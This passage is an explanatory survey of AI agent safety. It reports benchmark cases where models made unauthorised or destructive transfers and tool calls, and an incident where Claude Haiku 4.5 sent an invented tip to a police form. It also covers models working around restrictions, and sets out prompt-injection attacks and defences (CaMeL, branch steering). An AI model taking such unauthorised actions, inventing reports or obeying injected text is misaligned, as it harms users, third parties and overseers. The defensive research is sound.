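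The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Pairs with a missing tool were the easiest, averaging 67 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.7 percent on them. Pairs with conflicting evidence averaged 28 percent. The strongest models are much better at detecting that a tool is missing than at detecting a reason not to use an available one. Small differences between models mean little, because language models wrote the tasks and helped grade the answers, and each model tried each task only once.

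Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of 500 dollars after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send 5 million dollars, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something, correctly holding back in 58.5 percent of those tasks and 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for a report.

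Smaller models more often replace a missing tool with a damaging one. In another 200 conversations from the Berkeley benchmark, a function the task needs is missing at first. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls in them, more than twice as many as in the basic conversations.

### Restricting actions to resist prompt injection

The attack with `find` and `mv` relied on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a file name, an email or a web page. Developers can filter out such instructions or train models to ignore them, but neither method is certain to work. Several defences instead restrict what an agent can do even if an attacker deceives it.

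#### The action-selector pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the simplest of these as the *action-selector pattern*. The model translates a user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot might have three:

- fetch a link to the customer's last order
- refer the customer to the page for changing a password
- refer the customer to the page for changing payment details

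Instructions hidden in the order record can't affect the model, because the model never reads the record. The user's own message can still contain an attack, perhaps because the user copied text from a malicious website, but the attack can only make the model choose one of the three actions. The model can also choose the wrong action by mistake. Here a wrong choice wastes a few seconds of the customer's time, but it could do much more harm if the list included "cancel the last order".

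The pattern makes agents less flexible. The chatbot can't summarise the order or answer a request its developers didn't foresee. For the assistant that organises files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the pattern mostly removes the benefit of using a language model, since the model can't look at the files to judge which relate to tax.

In a looser method, the model sees the request, commits to a series of tool calls, and then carries them out. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the manager's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a call, but it can change what the email contains. If the plan leaves the arguments open, as with `find` and `mv`, an attacker may be able to do harm using only the planned calls.

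#### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. For the request about the schedule, it works like this:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a short program. The program reads the calendar, has the text formatted and emails the result to the manager.
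2. The interpreter runs the program and passes the calendar text to a quarantined model for formatting. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees the calendar text.
3. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments against a security policy, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

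This design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted text can't add steps to the program. It can still influence which existing branch runs and change the data passing through the program. The policies in the third step limit the damage from such changes if someone has written suitable ones. CaMeL doesn't check whether the program is right. If the privileged model wrote a program that paid the previous landlord, the interpreter would make the payment unless a policy forbade it.

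Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. It also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defence, the largest increases of any defence tested. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add instructions or filter text, because writing a whole program takes longer than writing a single tool call.

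#### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

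The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request from the coordinator as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore handled the planted instruction as a user request, and its program sent both the Slack message and the email.

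The agents had no security policies, so control-flow integrity was their only protection. Policies based on the origin of data would probably not have protected the messaging agent, because the applicants' details reached it as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved the problem by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the untrusted data.

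They then tested five models on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0 percent with separate channels. The 0.2 percent is an average over one set of attacks, whereas a guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows about the gap and targets it. Separate channels also reduced the number of tasks the agents could complete, though only modestly for the strongest models.

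#### Agents that use a screen

Some agents control a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the list of actions means little for these agents. `send_email` has a clear meaning, but `click(x, y)` may log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is at that position, so a policy can't sensibly allow or forbid clicking in general.

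The planning model also can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Foerster and colleagues had it write a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls on computer tasks, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo. The system retained at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest unprotected agents, and so lost far more than it did on AgentDojo. It improved some small open models by up to 19 percent, perhaps because the planning method helped them.

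An attacker can still exploit a branch that the plan contains, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included closing any cookie banner, the model that reads the screen gave the position of the fake one, and the click led to a website the attacker controlled. As with the misdirected rent, the action was permitted and the target was real.

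### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. No attacker was involved. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages described the murder and had a form for tips.

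Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which begins "I may have information regarding this case." The model then claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

The model submitted an invented tip about a real case through a real form on a police website, which accepted it. It is less clear whether the model was authorised to do this. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police invite tips from people who know something about a case, and that invitation doesn't cover invented tips. The submission may have fitted the assigned task, since filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page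 that has one. The false tip could have harmed the investigators and the victim's family, and a check against the user's purpose doesn't take their interests into account.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the tip probably did little damage. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several incidents, most of which involved Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. The tip seems different because no instruction clearly forbade it. Fortune reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before that step.

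Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches the behaviour. Without internet access, a model can't send a false tip, however it interprets its instructions, but Anthropic also can't test it on live websites.

A narrower restriction would block only form submissions. A list of permitted browser actions can't do this by itself, because pressing "submit" is a click like any other. Software between the browser and the internet could block requests that send data to a website, but this would also stop an agent from booking a table or searching on websites that use such requests for searches.

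A developer could instead require a person to approve each submission. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions, but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. A reviewer of the Philadelphia form would have needed to question whether a language model could have seen anyone in the street.
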